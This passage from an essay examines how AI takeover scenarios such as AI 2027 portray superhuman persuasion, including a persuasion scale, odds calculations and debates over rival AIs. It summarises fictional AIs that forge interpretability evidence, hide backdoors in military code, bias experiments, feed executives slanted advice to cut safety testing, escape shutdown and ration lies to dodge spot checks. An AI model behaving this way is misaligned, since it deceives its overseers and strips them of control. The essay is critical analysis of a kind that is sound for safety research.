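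Nothing similar existed for persuasion until recently. The nearest equivalent is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the participants' ratings with those of people who had chatted about something neutral. They also ran a four-round knockout tournament to find the best persuaders among 1,154 members of the public.

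An AI's persuasion score measures its skill, but it predicts less than an Elo rating does. Both players in a game have Elo ratings, which can be used to estimate the odds for that pairing. A persuasion score is an average over many listeners, and no general or senator has a rating for being hard to persuade. An AI could move the average voter by ten points without changing a committee's vote.

Persuasion also has different rules from chess. Chess players start with equal forces and have to move when their turn comes, but someone whom an AI is trying to persuade can leave, ask a colleague, or insist on a second opinion from people the AI has never met. The AI has options too, and unless the writer limits them, the reader can't judge whether a refusal would hold. Niven describes the same problem with detective stories in a passage quoted in *larry niven on science fiction mysteries* (2009).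 He asks how readers can anticipate the author "if all the rules are strange", since somebody might have "death-wished" the victim from outside the locked room. He thought a fair puzzle was possible, though only "with great difficulty". A scenario writer can make a persuasion step fairer by saying what the AI cannot do, and the doubt in Appendix O about brain-hacking text is a start.

The analogy is also limited because Vinge's principle, the non-fictional version of the law, covers only some activities. A genius has no advantage at noughts and crosses, because any careful player can force a draw. *What is Vinge's principle?* therefore confines the principle to "rich" domains, such as chess or geopolitics, and counts any domain as rich if people keep discovering better strategies in it. Persuasion probably passes that test, but a rich game still contains lost positions. A grandmaster who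 starts without a queen and both rooks will lose to a competent amateur. Bryan Caplan is confident that no ten words could make him kill himself, which amounts to claiming that a persuader limited to ten words starts from a lost position.

The chess comparison supports some persuasion steps better than others. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 starts from a strong position with the committee because its members are ready to trust it. It may also be able to win over the people who still suspect it, but it starts from a weak position with them, and its general superiority is much weaker evidence that it would succeed than it is with the committee. *AI 2027* would need to show more of how that happened.

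### Persuading and being clever

Vinge's law is about intelligence, and persuasive people are not always the most intelligent ones. A physicist can lose an argument about where to build a road to a more charming estate agent. Chiang describes J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) as generally considered the first fiction about superhuman intelligence. Its boy genius, Victor Stott, is cleverer than everyone he meets but wins almost nobody over. He frightens the educated and the superstitious alike, and another character warns him that a world unable to appreciate him can always resort to brute force.

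Machines can also have one of the two abilities without the other. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that language models can persuade without using theory of mind to plan what they say. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. If a speaker can persuade without this kind of planning, a writer may not have to outthink the audience to write persuasive lines.

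How far the law applies depends on how the AI persuades. Agent-5 gives the authorities "extremely compelling advice", supposedly better than any human expert could give. An author can't write that advice without knowing what it is, so the law applies in full. It hardly applies to Agent-5's rigged interpretability tool, because an author can describe a forgery without being able to build one. The graded scenarios fit this pattern, since they describe forged evidence in some detail but leave out the advice.

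An argument in a story doesn't have to work on the reader either. Chiang's story "Understand" is about a man whose intelligence rises far beyond the human range. In *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls it probably the best account he has read of attaining superintelligence, which he considers "an impossible topic". At the end of the story, a rival with the same abilities destroys the man by speaking one word, "understand". The word works only on someone in whom the rival has already planted a particular series of perceptions, so readers need only follow why it works on him. An author can likewise invent a character to whom some ordinary sentence matters enormously. In a forecast, though, the writer then has to explain how the AI found that person in a position of power.

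A reader's indifference is weak evidence about whether an argument would have worked, because the reader is not the general, has no war to prevent and can't reply. Suppose that a superhuman argument written for one general would leave 90 per cent of other people unmoved, and a mediocre argument 95 per cent. A reader who feels nothing should then multiply the odds that the argument is superhuman by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which barely changes them. Even in the live conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, just over half of the people who started out opposed to a policy did not support it after talking to the AI. A reader who is moved also learns little, except that a human author can write a moving speech. Writers who leave out the AI's words for fear that readers will be unmoved are therefore worrying too much about the reader's own reaction, when it matters more whether the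 reader can see why the target gave in.

Authors can also borrow from great human persuaders. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony may speak only if he doesn't blame the assassins. He keeps calling them honourable while he shows the crowd Caesar's wounds and mentions his will, until the crowd riots. A writer could have an AI praise a safety team in the same way while revealing, one at a time, the facts that discredit it. Such imitation can make the AI as persuasive as the best human speakers, but not more so.

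### Having a model write the passage

Until recently, an author who wanted help from a better persuader could only ask another human. AI systems can now out-persuade human experts in text conversations, so the author could ask a model to write the scene. The conformity experiment in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) used a similar request, telling a model that it was designing a persuasive dialogue "in the context of narrative creation". The model's lines had to be no longer than five sentences and answer objections from a human user and a second AI character named Yuu. A scenario writer could use the same prompt with a few changes to the names.

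A brief search found no takeover scenario whose writer reports using a model to write the AI's winning argument. There may be one on a blog, and a writer might have used a model without mentioning it.

The scene would probably be less mysterious than readers expect. Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information, faster. When they held it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. Its advantage was therefore mostly superhuman speed, which Niven considered the easier thing to write. In the main experiment, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and a typical conversation had six exchanges. The AI's side would therefore run to roughly 1,800 words, short enough for an appendix. The researchers have published example conversations that writers can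 consult, so an author can no longer justify leaving out persuasion at this level by saying that nobody could write it.

Having a model write the argument would still leave some problems. If the scenario is set in 2028, an argument that relies on many facts is hard to write, because the writer has to invent the facts and the reader can't check them. If the model can make up whatever figures would settle the matter, its task is also easier than a real persuader's. And if it writes the general's lines too, the general will give in whenever the plot requires. The exchange would be more convincing if someone who has held a similar job answered the model in the general's place, and if the writer published the conversation even if the model lost.

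Vinge's law also applies when a model writes the AI's lines. A model available in 2026 can supply the arguments of a 2026 model, but Agent-5 is supposed to be far more capable, so today's models can no more write its arguments than Campbell's writers could write a superhuman's. A scenario could show nearly all of the persuasion of next year's systems, but if it were about a superintelligence, it would still have to leave out whatever makes the superintelligence more persuasive than the model that wrote its lines.

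## How much persuasive power the plot needs, and whether it is a plot convenience

A scenario writer can avoid Vinge's law if the plot doesn't need a superhuman persuader, and *AI 2027* says that its plot doesn't. Appendix O states that the scenario is "intentionally not claiming that superintelligent AI can convince any human of anything". Agent-5 does ordinary office politics and lobbying, only very well. The appendix adds that the story would make sense as written if Agent-5 had no more political skill or charisma than "a typical corporate lobbyist". If anything, according to the appendix, the story understates what superhuman persuasion could do, because the plot makes so little use of it.

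This is a better defence than the comparison with chess because the reader doesn't have to take a superhuman ability on trust. If the plot works with an ordinary lobbyist, the writer's failure to show a superhuman one hardly weakens it. A reader can check whether the plot still works by substituting an ordinary lobbyist and following the events from there.

### The substitution test

The substitution test is whether the plot still works when a very good human persuader replaces the superhuman one. Appendix O uses a typical lobbyist instead, which is a stricter standard.

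Whether the plot still works without Agent-5's superhuman persuasion depends on which of its other advantages are removed too. Agent-5 is also a brilliant scientist with 400,000 copies, and it works about 100 times as fast as a human employee. If one human lobbyist took its place, the plot would collapse, but mainly because he would lack those other abilities and nobody would ask him to run the power plants. Appendix O replaces only the skill at persuasion and leaves Agent-5 its other advantages, such as giving better and faster advice than anyone else. This is a fair test, but it makes the claim more modest than it sounds, because even a lobbyist with average charm would be the most influential in history if he never slept, talked to most senior officials for hours every day and was usually right.

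A step can require an extraordinary persuader and still matter little to the plot, so it also helps to ask what would happen if the persuasion failed.

**The Oversight Committee.** No AI persuades anyone before the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The researchers who suspect Agent-4 argue their case, and less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise of extra safety training and better monitoring. Two changed votes would have reversed the result and led to the other ending. The most important decision in the scenario therefore requires only ordinary persuasive skill from the chief executive.

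Agent-5 then wins the committee's trust with evidence that includes the fake interpretability tool. Bernard Madoff similarly used forged account statements to run a fraudulent investment business for many years. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, repeatedly warned the American securities regulator from 2000 onwards, but its examiners failed to uncover the fraud, which collapsed in 2008 when Madoff ran out of money. The committee has even more reason to trust Agent-5, because it has already decided that things are probably fine. The step passes the test, provided that the human persuader also has the fake tool. Whether anyone could build such a tool depends on engineering rather than persuasive power.

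**The military build-up** passes too. In the late 1950s, American politicians and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the warnings helped justify a large build-up. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States had been ahead. Agent-5 has an easier case to make, because the Chinese weapons are at least partly real. The hardest part is persuading the generals to take humans out of the loop. Alex Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project reaches a similar outcome with less persuasion. In that story, the military stays reluctant to bring Agent-5 too close to its weapons and asks it only to develop narrower AIs for them. Agent-5 hides backdoors in the code, so it doesn't need to overcome the generals' doubts.

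**The dissenters who mellow.** A typical lobbyist would fail here, because a friendly talk with a company representative would probably confirm the dissenters' suspicions. A few exceptional people have won over listeners this hostile. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* mentions Daryl Davis, a black musician who befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan and got some of them to leave it. Agent-5's task is easier than Davis's, because the dissenters only mellow, and the disasters they predicted never came, so some have already admitted they were wrong. Still, it is hard to believe that a human persuader would succeed "often". But the plot hardly needs this success, because nobody in charge listens to the dissenters.

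**The chief executive's rise.** The early part of Kastner's ending has precedents. Good speeches and favourable coverage have made many business leaders popular, and Kastner compares his villain's post as a presidential adviser to those of Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. In the later part, the villain's personality cult grows to "unprecedented proportions", the President and Congress become figureheads, and other countries accept his rules for dividing up space. No human publicist has ever got a businessman that far with speeches and posts. Kastner likens the villain to a shogun ruling behind a powerless emperor, but the shoguns were military rulers.

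Kastner's villain could probably use the backdoors in the Pentagon's weapons to stage a coup instead of relying on persuasion, but "why bother?" The plot would therefore still work if persuasion failed, though it would be more violent.

### A scale of persuasive power

"Superhuman" persuasion can mean anything from slightly better salesmanship to commands that nobody can disobey. One scale divides this range into five levels and splits the fourth in two. It was written for arguments about what an AI confined to a computer could talk people into. The last column shows where the four steps fall on the scale.

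| Level | What the persuader can do | Steps that need it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuades less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman | None |
| 2. Ordinary human | Matches a friend who really wants something, or the best salesman at the local car dealership | The committee's trust; the military build-up |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Matches the most persuasive people in history, and can give followers entirely new goals | The dissenters who mellow |
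| 4a. Personalised mass persuasion | Does this to a great many people at once, with a different approach for each | The chief executive's rise |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Gets people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | None |
| 5. Arbitrary behavioural control | Makes a person do anything their body is capable of | None |

The plots depend most on the steps that need the least persuasion. The plot of *AI 2027* would stop if the committee lost its trust in Agent-5, but keeping that trust takes only level 2 persuasion. The plots could do without the steps that need level 3 or 4a. Appendix O is therefore largely right about *AI 2027*, but it would be wrong about Kastner's story, at least with the ending he chose.

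The scale's author would be surprised if anything above level 4a were possible, mainly because great intelligence can't always make up for a narrow channel of communication. An AI that can only talk has to learn enough about its listener to know what would work, and then communicate enough to make it work. An AI limited to 500 words would struggle to convince even a mediocre human to kill his grandmother, however clever it was. Two computers can show the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux. An attack designed for one would generally fail on the other, and someone who sees only the screens can't tell which attack to use. Similarly, an AI can learn from a conversation that a person would like a million pounds, but it can't learn from it which ten words would make that person's arm move.

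The argument is strong against level 5. Its author admits that the right brain state would produce any action a body can perform, and that experimenters have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons. But the experimenters did this by putting light-sensitive proteins into the rats' brains and shining light on them, which is a much wider channel than talk.

The channel argument matters much less for Agent-5, which can communicate far more. By December 2027 almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. If an official talks with it for two hours a day and it speaks half the time at 150 words a minute, the official hears 9,000 words a day, or 18 times the 500-word limit. Agent-5 also reads the company's internal messages and designs software for the government and the media. The channel argument is a better objection to a scenario in which a confined AI persuades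 someone to release it in one conversation.

Level 4a faces a different objection, which is that charismatic leaders owe much of their success to circumstances. Rasputin gained his hold over the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and people he hadn't charmed murdered him. Many leaders also had their posters on every street corner, and a confined AI has no such publicity. Kastner gives Agent-5 an equivalent by letting it run most social media feeds. It is less clear whether tailoring messages to each person would add much, because advertisers already divide the public into groups, and the scale's author doubts that dividing people into more than about a hundred types would make much difference.

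### From long shot to favourite

A reader of Kastner's story raised the same problem in terms of probability. The reader thought Agent-5 helped the chief executive mainly by slightly sabotaging his opponents and slightly biasing the media, and doubted that this could multiply his odds of becoming dictator by more than about ten. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) If his initial chance was 1 per cent, multiplying the odds by ten raises it to only about 9 per cent.

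Someone pointed out that *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at politics by December 2027. The reader agreed that an AI with such skills would probably succeed, but still found Kastner's claim much more extreme than *AI 2027*'s. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5's political achievement is to keep the race going even though China's leader has offered large concessions. The reader put the chance of that at more than 10 per cent even without manipulation. By contrast, Kastner's Agent-5 turns someone with less than a 1 per cent chance into the clear favourite.

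The two demands can be compared. If an outcome has probability *p*₀ without the AI's persuasion and *p*₁ with it, the persuasion has multiplied the odds by

[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)].

Raising a 10 per cent chance to 50 per cent multiplies the odds by 9. Raising a 1 per cent chance to 50 per cent multiplies them by 99, and making the man a clear favourite takes an even larger increase. So Kastner's plot needs the same character to multiply the odds by at least eleven times as much, even though the persuasion in both stories consists of advice, favours and good publicity. The starting probabilities are one reader's guesses, but any writer can make similar guesses for each step and see which steps require the most persuasion.

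Another commenter replied that Agent-5 would only have to match the best humans at politics, because there are millions of copies of it. The commenter's analogy was that a single humanoid robot would have to be vastly superhuman to defeat the American army, but a million robots with expert skill could probably do it. Kastner agreed that it is good to think of Agent-5 as distributed, nudging people all over the internet and learning what persuades each of them. He thought the chief executive would also be well placed to take credit for the benefits that Agent-5 brings.

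The army comparison works for elections, since a million persuaders can talk to a million voters. It works less well for a president or a party leader in Congress, who can listen to only one adviser at a time. Kastner's villain needs to persuade these leaders as well as the voters. More copies might help by researching what to say, but the most persuasive copy would still have to talk to each leader.

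Kastner also said that an earlier draft had a military coup. He changed it because he thought a superintelligence that could control robots well enough to defeat the human military could probably do something less heavy-handed. This assumes that an AI able to win a war could also gain a country's support, which takes a different skill. But he presents his story for the AI Futures Project as one of a few that seem about equally likely to him.

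### Four signs of a plot convenience

A persuasion step is a plot convenience if it removes an obstacle, takes the AI no effort or resources, never fails and meets no counter-persuasion. Counter-persuasion is anything rivals, critics, institutions or other AIs do to resist an attempt to persuade or to reverse its effects. Any one of these signs alone is no cause for suspicion, since some people are easy to convince, but a step that shows all four probably exists to get the writer past a difficulty.

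Every persuasion step removes an obstacle, so this sign is weak evidence of a plot convenience unless the obstacle exists only to be removed. The ambitious committee members in Kastner's story are such an obstacle. Agent-4 frightens them off in the same paragraph that introduces them, and they don't reappear as a threat. The suspicion of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* is a more substantial obstacle, because it drives two chapters and leads to a different ending when the committee takes it seriously.

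Agent-5 does have to give something up for its influence in *AI 2027*, mainly time. It mostly follows the rules, and does something nefarious only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. It could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027 but waits, because humans might still manage to switch it off. It also has to do excellent work for the people it is deceiving. In Kastner's story, foreign governments receive technology and medicine before they accept the rules for space. Agent-4, however, gives up nothing to warn the committee. An AI that lobbies its overseers about how much control they should have over it should arouse some suspicion, but none of them asks why it is so keen to advise them.

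Persuasion sometimes fails in both stories, but these failures never hinder the AI. In *AI 2027*, some officials refuse to use Agent-5 and lose out to competitors who do. In Kastner's story, the heads of the rival companies reject the results of their own audit, but the government overrules them. Once Agent-5 arrives in the race ending, only humans' failures to persuade matter. China's leader cannot secure a treaty, and the remaining critics are ignored.

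Those critics are the only ones who try to counter Agent-5's persuasion. They correctly point out that it seems to play down arguments for actions that would go against its interests, but their evidence is circumstantial, and people remember earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons and market crashes that came to nothing. *AI 2027* thus explains why the critics lose, but it gives them no equally capable AI on their side, and the one AI that understands what Agent-5 is doing, DeepCent's, makes a deal with Agent-5.

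By these signs, the committee's trust in Agent-5 in *AI 2027* is not much of a plot convenience, because Agent-5 has to earn it and the scenario gives the committee reasons to trust it. The warning to the committee in Kastner's story shows all four signs. The mellowing of the dissenters in *AI 2027* comes close to showing all four, but Agent-5 sometimes fails to win them over, and the plot gains little when it succeeds.

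### Who argues back

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario as a whole gives the leading AI godlike powers while leaving everyone else's ability to defend themselves roughly unchanged. He calls doom by super-persuasion "far from a slam-dunk" and argues that a person facing a superintelligent persuader should have the help of a slightly less superintelligent analyser that works for them.

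Buterin wants people to have AIs that are loyal to them and run on their own devices. An early example is a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for scams and rumours. He also wants information to come from many separate places, so that no single AI can control it. He concedes that equipping everyone would be very difficult in the time *AI 2027* allows, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs.

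Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that nobody in the story could supply the analyser. No American rival has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable as Agent-5. DeepCent's AI might be able to compete, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects that aligning it would set the company back more than three months.

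In the discussion below Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Abram Demski adds that the defensive technologies would all come from AIs, and that the best AIs in the scenario are working together. Those AIs could fail to produce any defence that would stop them, or produce a poor version. Yudkowsky doubts that defences would arrive in time even if the AIs weren't conspiring. He asks where he can find an AI that talks people *out* of AI-induced psychosis (delusions that some people develop while using chatbots), and why nobody built one beforehand.

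These replies explain why nobody has a strong analyser, but a weak one could still help. Early in the race ending of *AI 2027*, older AIs flag some of Agent-4's lies as suspicious, but the company ignores the alignment team's warnings. Later, ordinary critics notice the slant in Agent-5's advice without help from a superintelligence. So people detect the deception, but they can't get anyone in charge to act. Buterin's analysers would face the same problem unless officials trusted them more than the company trusts its alignment team.

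The exchange also shows a limit to Appendix O's claim that the plot can do without superhuman persuasion. Buterin's plan requires different AIs to control different parts of a country's defences. Kokotajlo gives three reasons why the United States wouldn't arrange its military that way: it would slow the country down in the race with China, the government has already decided that OpenBrain's AIs are safe, and those AIs are superhuman at politics and persuasion and will steer the decision. An ordinary lobbyist could exploit the first two, but the third depends on superhuman skill. The story as written works with a typical lobbyist's skill partly because nobody of comparable ability opposes Agent-5. When a reader adds an opponent, as Buterin does, Kokotajlo's defence of the plot relies partly on superhuman persuasion.

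Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be less "clean" than the scenario, whose writers were under pressure to keep it simple and short. He is talking about the final biological attack, but the point also applies to persuasion, since describing a rival campaign takes up space and rarely changes the ending. He invited Buterin to write a few-page alternative, and predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the analysers before OpenBrain can undermine them.

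### Dictators and the market for power

Some people doubt that an AI could take power by persuasion, even without a rival AI to oppose it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports that a friend of its author thinks the market for power is more or less efficient. Many capable people are already looking for ways to get power, so few easy ones remain. A hacker can break into a computer that was working normally a minute earlier, but when strange things happen in a society, people notice and push back.

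The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained power, so a superintelligence could too. It would help a group of ambitious people and put more effort into those who made progress. The author accepts that dictators need luck but denies that luck explains everything, since Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait. The author thinks it matters little that other people constrained such rulers, since Stalin still had enough power to get an atomic bomb built.

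The precedent shows that level 3 on the scale is sometimes enough to take over a country, so a plot of this kind does not need persuasion beyond human ability. It is less clear that anyone can do this reliably. Famous politicians usually rise once, in one country, and hardly any have repeated the feat somewhere very different, which suggests that their circumstances mattered as much as their ability. Many more people with ambitions like Lenin's ended up in prison or obscurity than in power.

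A portfolio makes up for some of this, but it creates a new risk. Suppose that each protégé has a 1 per cent chance of taking power, independently of the others. With 100 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If each also has a 2 per cent chance of revealing who is behind them, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The plan then succeeds only if a protégé takes power before the exposure, or if nobody believes the person who exposes it. The numbers are invented, but they show why a writer who draws on historical successes also has to account for the failures.

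One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power, and power would end up more evenly spread. Another asked what an AI would do with a country if it still needed humans to run everything. Someone replied that it would convince people that AI was safe, speed up the development of robots that could replace humans, and then take over, which is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*.

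The dictators are therefore better evidence for a slow, difficult takeover than for a smooth one. They spent years failing, made enemies, and used force against people they couldn't persuade. A scenario that relies on their example should include some of this, which would make it look much less like a plot convenience.

### Persuasion in the Sable story

Critics have raised similar objections to Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable. One argues that no level of intelligence guarantees a takeover, because the outcome also depends on how humans, and humans with AIs of their own, respond. The critic's main example is biology, where even a clever AI would need laboratory experiments that take time. The critic thinks the same reasoning applies to persuasion but doesn't develop the point. In this respect the critic prefers *AI 2027*, because its humans fail for plausible human reasons and might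 have acted differently.

A more detailed objection to AI manipulation appears in a critique of takeover stories by several writers. In one of these, an earlier story by Yudkowsky, an AI bribes or persuades a stranger to mix proteins for it. According to the critique, Napoleon and Hitler inspired loyalty partly through their physical presence and record of success, which an AI working through text or video would find hard to match. If it used a human front man, it would depend on him to keep its followers loyal. If it relied on money, governments could freeze its accounts. Another objection is that writers tend to define the AI as a skilled manipulator without explaining how it acquired the skill.

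The Sable story avoids some of this because Sable doesn't need loyal followers, and most of the people who help it don't know what they are part of. Human swindlers fool lonely people and employers every day, so the individual steps pass the substitution test at level 2. The difficulty, as with the portfolio of dictators, is secrecy. Sable must do this many times without anyone working out that the lonely people's new friends and the remote freelancers are the same AI, and more persuasive power would solve only part of that problem.

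### When the rivals have AIs too

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives the persuader capable opponents. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind at the start of 2027. Agent-4 is misaligned, as in *AI 2027*, but here it tries to escape when the humans become suspicious. Persuasion and manipulation play a larger part than in the earlier scenario and fail more often.

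In the first contest, the American President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, an aligned AI from Elaris Labs, to audit each other. Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating evidence from its own records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. In Kastner's story a rigged audit is enough to save the AI, but here the government concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and shuts it down. Agent-4 has created doubt, but the officials are willing to give it up without being certain it is misaligned because they have another AI to use.

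Agent-4 then spreads copies of itself and approaches the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It admits that they have reason not to trust it completely, but says they should trust the United States even less, and promises that they can switch it off whenever they like. It also offers some leaders personal gain. In the scenario, Agent-4 chooses these countries because, unlike the United States and China, they have no comparable AI of their own and are afraid of being left behind.

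The United States responds with threats and a better offer, so its counter-persuasion is mostly pressure and bribery. It warns that any government hosting Agent-4 will face trade restrictions and have its diplomats expelled. Countries that open their large data centres to inspection can share 15 per cent of America's AI computing power and use Elara-3, and the closest allies also get limited votes on the Oversight Committee. The closest allies and some other countries accept. More than a dozen refuse, including India, Brazil and Russia, and begin using Agent-4 cautiously for minor tasks.

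Because of this, the humans survive, whereas in the race ending of *AI 2027* almost everyone dies. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, so they negotiate. They take three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth, and Elara-3 looks after the rest for the United States and its allies.

Rivalry only partly explains the difference, because the scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the American government responds more competently, and either change would help the humans. Without an aligned Elara-3, the extra companies might only have given Agent-4 more partners. The scenario doesn't refute Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, because it includes the trustworthy second AI that Kokotajlo says *AI 2027* lacks.

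The new scenario also has a convenient plot step, this time one that benefits the aligned AI. After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre, Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are tempted to ignore them. Elara-3 argues that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are controlling many of the decisions behind the scenes and don't fear retaliation as humans do, and that the United States is in a good position to make a deal. The leaders agree, and the scenario shows no general or adviser disagreeing.

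## Ways to write the persuasion step

Elara-3's success with the American leaders would look less convenient if one general had disagreed and the reader could see why the others overruled him. A writer could add that general without being able to write superhuman speech. Most good ways of writing a persuasion step rely on things readers can judge for themselves, such as the listener's situation, a piece of evidence or a bargain.

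### Choose a listener who already wants to agree

In the AI Futures Project's story of competing AIs, the United States shuts down Agent-4, and Chinese researchers ask their own AI, Deep-1, to help interpret the published test results. Deep-1, which is secretly working with Agent-4, steers them towards the idea that Washington called Agent-4 misaligned because it wouldn't serve American ambitions. This appeals to China's leaders, who already believe that the United States wants to dominate the world. Readers can believe that the persuasion works without seeing Deep-1's words, because governments often think the worst of their rivals.

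In the scenario, this has only a limited effect. Most of the Chinese experts remain uncertain, and their company freezes its copies of Agent-4 anyway, partly for fear of sabotage. A willing listener may still have a stronger reason to refuse. But if the listener would have agreed without any encouragement, the scene is believable but the AI's persuasion makes no difference.

An AI can also create a problem that people then want it to solve. Later in the same story, Agent-4 helps hackers, terrorists and organised criminals. Some governments let it into their cyberdefence and policing, and crime then falls sharply. By then Agent-4 has leaked itself onto the open internet, so a police chief might know that criminals are using it and still conclude that only another copy could stop them.

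This method works less well when the plot needs a mass movement. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that even religions have trouble winning converts and have grown mostly through means such as high birth rates and military conquest. A story can plausibly include one official who is ready to agree, but the writer needs a better explanation for why ten million citizens would.

### Show what the AI produces

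An AI can persuade people with a working prototype, a forecast that comes true or the result of a test. The fake interpretability tool in *AI 2027* is an example. A commenter on Alex Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project suggested another example, in which an AI inside a company biases experiments to steer managers' conclusions about which options are feasible. The commenter thought this would be highly persuasive without wildly superhuman conversational skill.

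In a story, the company might be choosing between a fast training method and a slower one that makes hidden goals easier to spot. The AI tests the slower method with a badly chosen setting, the results are poor, and the managers drop it. Readers will wonder why no engineer tried a different setting. The writer has to explain this, or have an engineer try one months later and show how the AI copes.

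Honest evidence can mislead too. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wins more autonomy partly with "chillingly clear prototypes and visualizations" of what it could build. A prototype of a better power plant is evidence that Agent-5 can design power plants, but not of what it will do once it runs them. A committee or a writer could easily confuse the two.

### Tell it from the listener's side

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the reader in the place of a busy politician whose AI wants to turn him against a longtime adviser. The AI reports that the adviser is undermining him. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work all week. A think tank publishes graphs, fabricated by the AI, showing that the adviser's foreign policy advice has been consistently bad. Angry emails arrive from constituents,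 some real and some not. When the politician asks for evidence in the adviser's favor, the AI gives him the weakest arguments it can find.

The persuasion takes a month. The politician had once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then spent hours helping him limit the political damage.

The post quotes none of the AI's argument. Readers can see what the politician saw and ask whether they would have believed it, so they don't need to find the AI persuasive themselves. They also know the AI is lying, which makes it easier to notice when he might have found out.

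The weakness of this method is that the writer controls everything the listener sees. The adviser never gets to defend himself, although he has known the politician for years and could presumably walk into his office. The politician doesn't ring the think tank either. A longer version would be much stronger if it included both conversations and the politician still believed the AI.

The target doesn't even have to know that anyone is trying to influence him. In the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a researcher has unwittingly started the program that becomes a hostile AI. He means to tie up some loose ends from his paper, but he keeps getting outrageously stupid replies on social media and can't resist answering. The story shows only an alert bubble and the researcher forgetting his work, but the reader can guess where some of the replies come from,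 because copies of the AI are already harassing researchers on social media.

### The adviser whom nobody checks

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also gives a general account of why the politician would believe his AI. He does better when he trusts it, because it is usually right. He is in danger only if he fails to notice that one claim is wrong, or notices and doesn't look into it. The paper argues that people go wrong by picturing a salesman, because customers know that a salesman wants something and are ready to refuse.

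The author lists things that shape what people believe, including a source's past record, colleagues' opinions, respect for authority, repetition, self-interest and evidence. Nearly all of them favour the AI, which has a good record, advises the colleagues too and chooses which evidence to present. A habit of checking claims is the hardest for the AI to exploit, but checking takes time, and officials who distrust their AIs may lose out to rivals who don't. *AI 2027* describes a similar dependence, in which officials who lost Agent-5 would feel as if they had to work without a laptop and had been abandoned by their best friend.

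The author believes such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as distrusting a loyal aide, but could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The argument assumes a pessimistic case, in which the AI is trying hard to deceive, different AIs may work together, and nobody has taken precautions. Possible precautions include placing rival AIs where they can catch each other's lies and preventing copies of one AI from sharing a large memory.

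This kind of AI would have to ration its lies. Suppose the politician's staff check a random 5 per cent of what it tells him. A single lie has a 5 per cent chance of being checked, but if the AI tells ten, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Staff would probably also look harder at a claim that could end someone's career. A scenario in which none of the AI's lies is checked is therefore believable with one or two important lies, but much less so with fifty.

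The adviser becomes more dangerous when several people consult it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a fictional company, Prometheus, whose chief executive, Cindy Chen, worries about falling behind in the AI race. The company's AI research program is at least twelve weeks from internal deployment, mainly because of safety testing. Chen consults Oracle, the company's internal AI, and then proposes to her executives and board that they cut the testing short. Oracle has already been reminding the chief technology officer of every time a safety requirement slowed the engineers down, and telling the chair of the board that AI takeover is science fiction and that economic risks deserve more attention.

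The scenario had to be specific enough for experts to assess in a study. It identifies three listeners and what two of them have been hearing, without making Oracle eloquent. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a framework for testing models, lists similar behaviour as signs of "leadership manipulation": adapting to the user's role, presenting safety measures as too restrictive, and giving different people different information. A writer can use these signs to work out how someone might catch the AI. If the technology officer and the chair compared notes, they would find two different messages but no contradiction. They might not see what Oracle had left out without a third person who knew how often the safety tests had prevented a failure.

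#### What would the AI convince people of?

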